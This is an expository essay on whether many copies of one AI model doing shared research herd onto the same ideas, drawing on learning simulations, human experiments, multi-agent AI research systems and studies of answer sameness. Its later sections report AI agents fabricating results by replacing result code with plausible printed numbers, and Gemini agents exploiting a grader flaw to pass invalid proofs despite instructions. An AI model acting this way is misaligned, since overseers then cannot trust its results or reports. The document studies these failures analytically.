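Now suppose that all 50 members start with the same beliefs, with ten facts right, ten wrong and ten blank. The code begins with nothing right, so all 50 members are better informed than it is. Even with $p_2$ as low as 0.1, the chance that the code fails to adopt a given opinion of theirs in the first period is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. After one period the code will very likely contain all 20 opinions, including the ten wrong ones. No member then has more facts right than the code or disagrees with it, so learning stops with a third of the facts right.

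The varied organization does better because somebody in it nearly always has the right answer. The chance that none of the 50 random members has the right answer to a particular question is $(2/3)^{50}$, or less than two in a billion. A real AI model would start with much better beliefs than March's members, but a group of its copies would still finish this process knowing only what one copy knew at the start. Slower learning wouldn't help, since it can only preserve differences that already exist.

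Research copies run experiments, so they come to differ. Suppose each of the 50 copies tests one fact at random before the next round of sharing. Together they cover about 82% of the 30 facts. March's code would still learn almost nothing from them, because it follows the majority of the better-informed copies. On any given fact, the one or two copies that tested it are outnumbered by those that tested something else and still agree with the code. A copy that has just corrected an error would also be likely to readopt it from the code. A shared memory that works by majority vote would have the same flaw, but recording the evidence behind each claim could let one good experiment outweigh the untested opinions of the other 49 copies.

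### Following the leader

People in research groups also imitate whoever is doing best. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated this on an NK landscape, a standard representation of problems whose parts interact. A solution is a string of $N$ yes-or-no choices, and its value is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i;\, x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_K}),$$

where the contribution of each choice depends on that choice and on $K$ others. The contributions are random numbers. If $K = 0$, a searcher can settle each choice separately and is sure to find the best solution. If $K = N-1$, changing one choice changes every contribution, so a solution's value reveals nothing about its neighbours' values. A given solution is then better than all $N$ of its neighbours with probability $1/(N+1)$. With $N = 20$, that makes about 50,000 local peaks among a million solutions, and a searcher who changes one choice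 at a time will probably stop on a mediocre one. Researchers commonly use $N = 20$ and $K = 5$, which gives a landscape between these extremes.

Lazer and Friedman's agents adopted the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a single change to their own. Well-connected groups took an early lead because good solutions spread quickly, but poorly connected groups later overtook them. Once all 100 agents have adopted the same solution, they have only 20 single changes to try, and if none is an improvement, they are all stuck. More frequent imitation had the same effect as more connections.

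*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) found that groups whose members imitate each other can do worse than groups whose members don't communicate. On a complex landscape, the best solution found by 16 fully connected agents that only imitated each other was worse than the best found by 16 agents working alone. Imitation raised the average, because every agent ended up with the leader's solution, but a higher average helps little when the group needs only one good solution.

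March also considered organizations that compete to be first. Against a single rival, an organization improves its chance of winning by raising its average performance, however variable its results are. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more and the average matters less. Several independent projects may therefore have a better chance of winning than one coordinated project with a higher average.

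*Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) extended March's model so that members learn directly from each other. The version published in 2010 divided the organization into small subgroups and varied the number of links between them. The organization learned most when the subgroups were nearly separate but had a few links. The separation let each subgroup develop its own beliefs, and the links let good ones spread.

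How much connection hurts a group also depends on whom its members imitate. *Better than best* (Wu, 2023) showed that a group whose members follow any better solution, picked at random, can outperform a group whose members always follow the best one. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) compared agents that imitated the best performer with agents that conformed by adopting the most common solution among those they observed. Slow networks did better when agents imitated the best performer, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but fast networks did better when agents conformed. One likely reason is that a conforming group doesn't switch to a new solution as soon as one member finds it.

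Akçakır and colleagues also studied agents that use their connections to ask each other for ideas instead of copying each other's solutions. Each agent in their model has one of 100 skills, and so does each cell of the grid they search. An agent can see the eight cells around it, plus any cell within six steps that matches its skill. About 104 cells lie in that wider range, so on average the agent sees one of them. If it consults 15 colleagues with various skills, it sees about 15. When agents mostly consulted each other, the fully connected group did better than the group connected in a line. The best plan was to consult first and imitate later, which produced good solutions and then spread the best one to everybody.

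If all 16 agents had the same skill, however, consulting the other 15 would show an agent no cells it couldn't already see. The agents could then use their connections only to imitate each other, which is when dense networks do harm in this model. Copies of an AI model would gain from asking each other for ideas only to the extent that their contexts led them to suggest different things.

### How bad luck spreads

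Imitation isn't necessary for fast sharing to do damage. Zollman (2007) showed that it can also mislead scientists who share only data and reason about it correctly. He used a model from the economists Bala and Goyal. Imagine doctors choosing between an old drug, A, which is known to work half the time, and a new drug, B, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact B works with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$, but the doctors think it might be $0.5-\varepsilon$. Each doctor gives $n$ patients whichever drug she currently prefers, then updates her belief using her own results and those of her contacts. If $s$ out of $n$ patients recover on B, the odds that B is the better drug change by a factor of

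$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2s-n}.$$

Everybody knows how well A works, so patients on A provide no new information. If every doctor mistakenly comes to prefer A, nobody collects more evidence about B, and the mistake is never corrected.

Zollman set B's success rate at 0.501 and gave each doctor 1,000 patients per round. That rate is so close to A's that about 46% of batches make B look worse. In a complete network, where all the doctors are in contact, they all see the same few unlucky batches at once and can all give up on B. In a cycle, where each doctor has two contacts, some doctors don't see those batches and keep testing B. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

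The history of stomach ulcers is a common example. Scientists first proposed a bacterial cause in 1875. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. He found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then abandoned the idea and worked on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established the bacterial cause decades later and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

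Copies of one model that share all their results would always have the same beliefs, so in Zollman's model they would act as a single scientist with many patients. If their starting belief that B is better is below one half, none will ever try B. Among ten doctors with starting beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that nobody tries B is only 1 in 1,024.

If $\pi$ is above one half, all the copies start on B and can still be unlucky. When B really is better, the odds against it have the same expected value after each round as before it. That limits the chance that the copies will ever give B up to at most

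$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For $\pi = 0.6$ the limit is 67%, and for $\pi = 0.9$ it is 11%. The actual risk depends on how much data the copies collect before they update. Suppose $\pi = 0.6$ and B works 50.1% of the time. If 1,000 copies run 1,000 trials each before updating, they will wrongly abandon B only about 2% of the time. If the laboratory's computers allow just one trial per copy in each round, the risk is about 62%. Adding copies therefore reduces the risk only if it increases the total number of experiments.

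### Larger groups and clearer evidence

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) and found that sparse communication helps only in a small range of them. With ten scientists, the benefit fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 trials is misleading only about 5% of the time, and the group's combined results hardly ever are. The benefit also shrank when each scientist collected more data per round or the group was larger.

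With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few laboratories would wait about a hundred times longer to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

Rosenstock and colleagues also reexamined a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. Agents that rarely explored did better in a cycle, while agents that explored often did better in a complete network. Both effects shrank when the better option was easier to recognize.

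They point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. A community can instead protect itself by keeping some members on the less promising theory or by requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory. Stubborn starting beliefs can also protect it, but in a later version of Zollman's model, stubborn scientists who communicated little often failed to agree.

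These replies weaken the case for slow sharing when evidence is plentiful. They give less reason to trust fast sharing in frontier research, where a laboratory may be able to afford only a few large training runs and the difference between two methods may be smaller than the noise. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which model settings describe real scientific communities.

### What happens with people

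Mason and Watts (2012) tested the idea on people by having groups of 16 search a two-dimensional landscape for high payoffs in eight different communication networks. The well-connected groups clearly did better. Barkoczi and Galesic reproduced this result in simulation with agents that conformed, and Akçakır and colleagues did so with agents that collaborated. Both simulations suggest that real people do more than imitate the leader. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They found that one sentence telling the agents to randomize their first move mattered over three times as much as the choice of network.

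Slower networks did better in other experiments. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted only solutions that beat their own, much as Lazer and Friedman's agents did. The task also resembles AI research more than searching a map for high points does.

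In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), people guessed numbers and could see their neighbours' scores. Networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. Differences between the problems may therefore partly explain the conflicting results.

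The kind of information people share also matters. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), 16-person groups solved a complex problem in networks of different shapes. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied facts but came up with less varied theories to explain them. Telling other copies that a file is duplicated shares a fact and leaves them free to work on anything. "Smaller steps are the way forward" is closer to a theory, and copies that accept it have less reason to try other approaches.

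### One adviser for everyone

A group can converge without its members talking to each other if they all ask the same AI system for advice. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 100 scientists on an NK landscape with 20 choices. In each round, a scientist either learned from someone else or changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. The AI could advise only on the last four choices, but it could suggest changing all four at once. Scientists ignored advice that would have made them worse off.

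O'Brien and colleagues compared two kinds of adviser. The general adviser picked one of the ten most successful scientists at random and passed on that scientist's last four choices. The personalized adviser tried all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommended the one that worked best with the asking scientist's other 16 choices. They also tested a mixed community in which only half the scientists had the personalized adviser.

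In the first set of simulations, scientists consulted the AI instead of learning from colleagues. With the general adviser, they did well in the early rounds but then settled on a poor solution, and their research practices became alike much faster than those of scientists without AI. The personalized adviser gave the best results when it replaced colleagues a quarter of the time. When it replaced them three-quarters of the time, scientists also settled too early, and the mixed community did best.

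In the second set, scientists consulted the AI instead of exploring. The general adviser, which now passed on the choices of the single most successful scientist, always produced the worst results. Four choices that suit one scientist's work often clash with another's, so in later rounds scientists usually rejected the advice, but they had still used a turn they could have spent exploring. The same problem arose later with the personalized adviser. Once a scientist has the best four choices to go with the other 16, the AI can't improve on them until one of those 16 changes. With heavy use, a community in which everyone had the personalized adviser did worse than one without AI, while the mixed community did better than both. Its members with AI made quick early gains, and the others kept exploring after the advice had stopped helping.

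Frequent use of the personalized adviser became an advantage on a much more rugged landscape, with $K = 10$. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that changing one choice at a time is less effective there, so changing several together helps.

The simulated scientists started in different places and shared only an adviser. In a swarm of copies, the researchers and the adviser would all run on the same model. A daily digest that sends every copy the same summary of the leading approach would resemble the general adviser. A search tool that tailors its answers to each copy's experiment would be closer to the personalized one.

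### Which assumptions fit copies

Most of these models assume that nobody is in charge. Their agents pursue whatever looks best, and only the network or the speed of learning keeps some of them on other options. A laboratory can instead assign 50 copies to an unpopular method and keep them there until they have run a set number of trials. People may resist such an assignment because they want credit for a success, and economists also worry that people will leave risky experiments to others and use the results. Copies that work toward a common reward have much less reason to resist the assignment or leave the experiments to others.

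Another assumption in the models of imitation is that a group keeps no record of the solutions it abandons. When one of Lazer and Friedman's agents adopts a new solution, its old one is lost unless another agent still has it. A swarm can save every abandoned version of its work along with the results, and a copy can reopen one in seconds. If the swarm gets stuck, its members can return to the versions they were working on before they all followed the leader. Fast sharing then still gives the swarm an early lead, but with a much smaller disadvantage later.

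The scientists in Zollman's model already remember every result, so perfect recall wouldn't prevent their error. They go wrong when they stop collecting data on the better option. A copy that reads a record of discouraging trials a month later will be just as discouraged, and copies with the same weights will probably all interpret the record the same way. To find the mistake, some copy has to repeat the experiment even though it expects to fail.

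The models assume that members begin with different beliefs, and this is the assumption that fits copies worst. March, Zollman, and Lazer and Friedman all gave their agents random starting points, and slow communication helped by preserving that variety. Copies must get their variety from chance and from their own experiments. Of the 1,000 copies that choose between experiments A, B and C, for example, about 100 start on C, the least popular choice. Slower sharing would give those 100 time to find out whether C works before the news about A reaches them, but it would not produce an experiment D that no copy had thought of.

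## What happens when research agents share results

Models by March and by Lazer and Friedman predict that fast sharing gives a group an early lead but reduces its variety later. Several research teams have now given AI research agents a shared memory and measured the results. Most checked whether sharing gave the agents an early lead, but only a few checked whether it reduced variety.

### Gains from a shared memory

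A shared memory can be as simple as a library of papers. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a preprint server for "agent laboratories", small groups of agents that read the literature, run experiments and write up the results. All the laboratories ran on the same model, o3-mini. They looked for better ways to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 problems in a mathematics test. Without special prompting, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of them.

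A laboratory that read five of its own earlier papers before writing each new one reached 78.2% after 40 papers. When it could read only the human literature, it stalled at 73.4 to 73.8% after about ten papers. Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories in parallel. Each wrote 40 papers and could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. The best method from these laboratories scored 79.8%, and the three averaged 78.7%. Three more laboratories that could build only on their own papers averaged 77.4%.

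Most of the gain therefore came from a laboratory's access to its own past work, which added about four points. Access to the other laboratories' work added a little over one point, or six or seven problems out of 500. The 79.8% record is weaker evidence, because the laboratories picked their best methods by their scores on those same 500 problems. Any record score is partly luck, and a lucky score is more likely among 120 papers than among 40.

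Sharing results saved time. The three parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, they wrote about 21 in total, so they got there sooner but with about the same amount of work. Over the whole experiment, the parallel laboratories cost $280 and the single laboratory cost $92. The parallel laboratories also sometimes tested similar ideas because they couldn't see each other's unfinished work.

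Agents can also share their experiments as they go. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, work as a team. Three analyst agents proposed experiments and the other six ran them. The team shared a forum, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends, and the best program so far, called the "champion", which they tried to improve with each new experiment.

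One task was to improve how a small language model trains in five-minute runs. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65 to reach the same score. After 50 experiments, the team was at 0.9777 and the single agent at 0.9790. That gap could be chance, because repeated runs of the same setup varied with a standard deviation of about 0.0007.

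A second test gives better evidence. The team and a single agent both started from the 0.9777 champion with the same list of dead ends. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, although one of the seven only recalibrated the starting champion's score. The single agent ran on the same model but never proposed the first change that worked for the team. Copies with different roles can evidently search more widely than one copy working alone, but the team also used more tokens, because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments and not the amount of thinking.

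To find out what the sharing contributed, they removed parts of the system and ran it again on four tasks:

| Task | Shared log and comments | Shared log, no comments | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
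| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system won on every task, and agents that shared nothing did far worse on cell communication. But on both drug tasks, agents that shared a log but couldn't comment on each other's work did worse than agents that shared nothing. Perhaps they all built on a poor champion that a critic would have questioned. Each score comes from a single run, though, so the reversal may be due to chance.

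Adding agents didn't reliably help. Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the team of 14 was never the best. On one task, predicting how mutations affect how the coronavirus spike protein binds, the score fell from 0.874 with 2 agents to 0.506 with 14.

### Building on other agents' work

On a public platform, agents can build on work by other people's agents. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Agents can see the best solutions so far, discuss them, and submit improvements for automatic checking. By May 2026, agents on the site had set records on 11 problems.

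One problem that agents on EinsteinArena worked on was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, which you can check with seven coins. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but Google's AlphaEvolve system had found an arrangement of 593 spheres. The agents first reached 594 and later 604.

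Bianchi and colleagues traced how the agents got to 594. Each attempt received a penalty for overlapping spheres, and a valid arrangement needed a penalty of zero. At first, the agents made small refinements to one another's attempts. One agent then found a different kind of arrangement, with a penalty of 0.156, and several agents refined it for a long time. They were stuck until another agent found a new arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119. Further refinements brought the penalty almost to zero. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then noticed that most of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them produced an exact solution.

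The group needed both the polishing and the jump, and the shared record let agents that were good at one use results from agents that were good at the other. But the agents ran on a variety of models, and different people had designed them. Copies of one model might have polished the 0.156 arrangement just as well without ever making the jump. The record also shows who borrowed from whom, but it is hard to tell from that how far each agent would have got alone.

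The same difficulty arises with Station, a simulated research community whose agents choose their own projects and publish in a common archive. Wesley (2026) reports in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* that Station's agents obtained new results on five mathematical problems without a central coordinator. They also produced theorems explaining why their constructions work.

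Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested Station on research that has no score to guide it. They took the questions from three recent conference papers, withheld the answers, and counted how many of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered. Station's six agents recovered 62.7% on average. Two systems with more centralized control recovered 14 to 21% with about the same experiment time. Station's agents also came from three model families, and a supervisor kept each agent from abandoning its project too soon. Any of these differences could have contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the archive helped.

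### Crowding around a leader

The most direct evidence of herding comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, the experiment with 936 agents. Rehaan Ahmad led it with Schmidgall, who had also built AgentRxiv. The project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People chose the topics and paid for the computers, but the rules left the coding, debugging and writing to the agents. The agents produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves.

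Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents did the same when they copied the best solution they could see. Maier gives no figures for the controlled trials, so it is unclear how strong the crowding was or whether it made the final results worse. It is also unclear whether copies of a single model would crowd more, because the society's agents ran on a mix of models.

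What the agents share probably matters. Agents that share a list of dead ends can avoid them and still choose different directions, whereas a table of scores draws their attention to one approach. EinsteinArena had a public leaderboard, which Bianchi and colleagues worry may encourage agents to chase small, quick gains instead of slower, more promising work.

Gao and colleagues' system had rules to prevent crowding. Whenever an analyst proposed two experiments, the experiments had to explore different directions, and at least one normally had to be a bold change. An analyst proposing to revisit a dead end had to explain what would be different this time. If recent proposals had become too similar, the analysts reopened the discussion of what the teams should work on.

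Station delays sharing instead. For the first 20 of its maximum 150 turns, a new agent can't access other agents' messages or the common archive, although it can read notes left by its own predecessors. This gives it time to form its own view before it sees the consensus, much as slow learning preserved disagreement in March's model. Neither project tested its safeguards against crowding on their own. When Gao and colleagues removed the analysts, the score on the heart-channel task fell from 0.867 to 0.738, but the analysts did much more than enforce variety.

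### Rigour and novelty

Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues also compared the society's output with human research. Two Gemini models, which were not told who wrote each paper, rated 202 agent studies and matching human preprints on a ten-point scale. According to Maier, the agents' studies scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance.

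The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The procedure seems to explain the rigour better than anything about the agents.

The gap in novelty was much larger in a second comparison, on continual learning, which concerns how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The agents more often diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and stopped there.

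This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for new ideas and improvements over earlier methods. The agents' studies had not been selected this way, and their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. The comparison with ordinary preprints avoided that problem and showed a much smaller gap, but it relied on AI judges to recognize novelty. The real difference is probably between the two results.

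Weak judgment about what to study may be part of the explanation. Du and Chung asked an author of one of their three test papers to rate 24 proposals from Station's agents for research that went beyond the paper's findings. The author gave three-quarters of the proposals 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

There was no matching society of isolated agents, so we can't conclude that sharing caused the society's lack of novelty. The agents also seem to have built very little on each other's work, although they had access to all of it. Their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce. By contrast, AgentRxiv's laboratories regularly revised earlier methods, giving the new versions names such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2", and their scores rose as they did so. Even there, Schmidgall and Moor judged that the better discoveries were mostly variations on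 existing techniques.

### How bad results spread

Agents that share results pass on mistakes as easily as discoveries. Some of AgentRxiv's papers contained invented results. In some cases, an agent trying to fix a program had deleted the code that computed the results and left code that printed plausible numbers. Schmidgall and Moor checked the programs by hand before reporting any scores, but the laboratories could read each other's papers as soon as they appeared.

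An honestly reported result can do similar damage if it was lucky. In Gao and colleagues' system, every agent built on the same champion, so a useless change accepted by luck would affect all later comparisons. To limit this "champion pollution", they accepted a change at once only if it beat the champion by more than $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repeated runs. A smaller improvement had to beat the champion again in a second run.

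This rule is less strict than it sounds. Suppose a change has no effect, the noise follows a bell curve, and the champion's recorded score equals its true average. The chance of accepting the change is then

$$0.023 + 0.477 \times 0.5 \approx 0.26,$$

where the first term is the chance of a very lucky first run and the second is the chance of two mildly lucky ones. Without the second run, half of all useless changes would get in. Once a lucky result becomes champion, its inflated score is harder to beat, which keeps out more useless changes but also some good ones.

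A Google DeepMind case study published in September 2026 describes a much faster failure. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had a message board, private messages and a shared library that automatically received every proof the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating. In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a weakness in the grading program that let it pass off invalid proofs as valid. Other agents found these proofs in the library and learned the trick from them. Within 27 minutes, the system had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

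The rules made cheating tempting because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, and honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent that had seen others cheat without consequences and decided the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more used it after first refusing. Another 62 never noticed what was happening.

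The other 24 agents objected. They warned their colleagues, filed bug reports and refused to continue, and some demanded that the organizers reopen the problems. They made up almost two-thirds of the 38 agents that either used the trick or opposed it, although all 38 ran on the same model. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and had seen different messages and proofs, so they approached the choice with different contexts. This variety could protect a swarm, as long as the agents that object can do something about the problem.

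Some agents objected to the cheating, but nobody was reading their complaints during the run, and they had no way to remove a false proof from the shared library or challenge another agent's claim. Anthropic likewise found that agents struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. The DeepMind researchers still don't recommend cutting off communication between agents, because the objectors discovered the cheating by reading the same library that spread it.

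An agent with some authority had more success in the society of AI scientists. One laboratory had founded a journal with an agent as its editor. When the journal's referees were temporarily unavailable, the editor read the code behind three submissions. Within 15 minutes it found that in each case the code did not quite do what the paper claimed, and it posted a warning. Maier reports that another agent checked its own submission 100 seconds later, discovered that the test answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

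## How similar the ideas of copies are

Research agents can converge on a leader's ideas because they have all seen its results. Copies of a model can also converge without any contact, by giving the same answer to the same question. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking one model a question many times and comparing the answers. Each question is asked in a fresh session, which amounts to asking a different copy.

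Most of these comparisons use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The method is cheap enough for millions of comparisons, but it doesn't separate wording from meaning. "Raise the learning rate early in training" and "lower the learning rate early in training" would probably get a very high score, although they are opposite experiments. Two descriptions of the same experiment in different words might well get a lower one.

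### Many answers to one question

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for brainstorming, and studied how much models' answers varied. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also resembled each other. When 25 models answered a request 50 times each, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own style, all 50 would have come from one model. In the paper's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers seemed to fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

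In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) argued that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similar ideas than it appears. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But a sentence that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief will score much higher than that, despite their different ideas, because they share a topic, language and approximate length. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different.

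Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. At least 61% of the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists.

They also counted the metaphors directly, without using embeddings. Two clusters described the answers poorly, because rivers appeared in 90.2% of the original answers they had access to and weaving in only 3.3%. In a new set of answers from 15 more recent models, 617 offered a single metaphor, and 85.1% of those chose a river. By the measure used earlier for crowded projects, the effective number of metaphors was at most 1.4, so the answers look more crowded than two equal clusters would. Other metaphors did appear in small numbers, so a laboratory that samples many copies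 would find some of them.

Neither paper compares the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so human poets might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided both problems by asking questions so simple that a program could compare the answers letter by letter. He asked 105 models to name something in each of 96 categories, such as a tree, a tool or a cheese, up to eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In the 20 categories that published surveys of people also covered, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first answers. In the 14 categories with full human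 data, and with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The comparison is rough because the people were mostly American students around 2004, who had to list as many examples as they could. Their answers were less varied than the models' in one category, countries, where two-thirds of them named their own. Answering "oak" is also not a mistake, since nobody asked for an unusual tree. Asking for something unusual does add variety, but many answers still coincide. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for a fruit produced four different fruits, and a request for an unusual fruit produced twelve, but 44% of the answers were durian.

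### Where the sameness comes from

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text in many different ways. Developers then usually train it in several more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people or other models like better. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for results such as a correct solution to a math problem. Many researchers have blamed these later stages for the loss of variety. Preference training seemed the most likely cause, since it pushes a model toward whatever raters like most.

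Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured similarity in two families of open models after each training stage. Most of it was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Typical similarity scores were above 0.7, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so the scores alone don't prove that the ideas had converged. Their experiment counting metaphors is more convincing.

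The researchers trained a base model on about 1,000 ordinary examples, including 30 that showed the format of a metaphor but none about the test topics. The model still favored one metaphor for most topics, and this preference must have come from pretraining. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added metaphor's share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92% when the model already favored it, but reached at most 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. A single example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

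Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is slightly too strong, because the model did learn an odd metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions. They also got uniform answers without fine-tuning. A base model gave varied metaphors for time when it only had to complete a sentence, but when they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river.

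Parikh's results mostly agree. Before fine-tuning, 23% of the answers from an open model with 32 billion weights matched the most common answer among the 105 models. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and only to 57% after the remaining stages. Part of the jump occurred because base models have trouble answering questions at all. Among about six leading answers, the base model already gave the highest probability to the most common one in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning didn't raise that share. "Serendipity" is an exception. The base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but it was the top answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%.

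Training after pretraining can restore variety as well as remove it. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and the newer V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and V3.2 did so in only 7. How similar a model's copies are therefore depends on choices the developer makes after pretraining, although pretraining seems to determine which answers they converge on.

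### Research ideas from the same papers

Research ideas might behave differently from metaphors. An early experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in 2024, with more than 100 language-processing researchers, suggested that models could propose ideas that seem highly novel, though often less feasible than human ones. Such experiments judge ideas one at a time, so a thousand copies could all do well by proposing the same excellent idea.

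In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at the whole range of ideas instead. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of each paper's earlier works, and each model proposed an idea. To avoid comparing wording, the researchers used a language model to sort every idea by which of seven kinds of gap it addressed and which of seven kinds of method it used. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them.

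The models proposed connecting existing work much more often than people did. Between 47 and 64% of the models' ideas started from a gap between disconnected lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23 and 39% proposed a synthesis as the method, compared with 5%. Chen and colleagues report the spread as a normalized entropy $H$, which is 1 when all seven kinds are equally common. Since $7^H$ is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy, their figures correspond to about 6.1 kinds of gap for people and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models. (This effective number is defined slightly differently from the one for crowded projects, but has the same interpretation.) The difference in methods was smaller, with 6.0 kinds for people and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models.

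Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to look for research gaps across the papers they had read. A person given six abstracts and that instruction might also suggest connecting them. The result shows that a model has a strong tendency in how it approaches problems, which copies with the same weights would share. It doesn't show how often copies would propose the same idea, since two copies could connect the papers in different ways.

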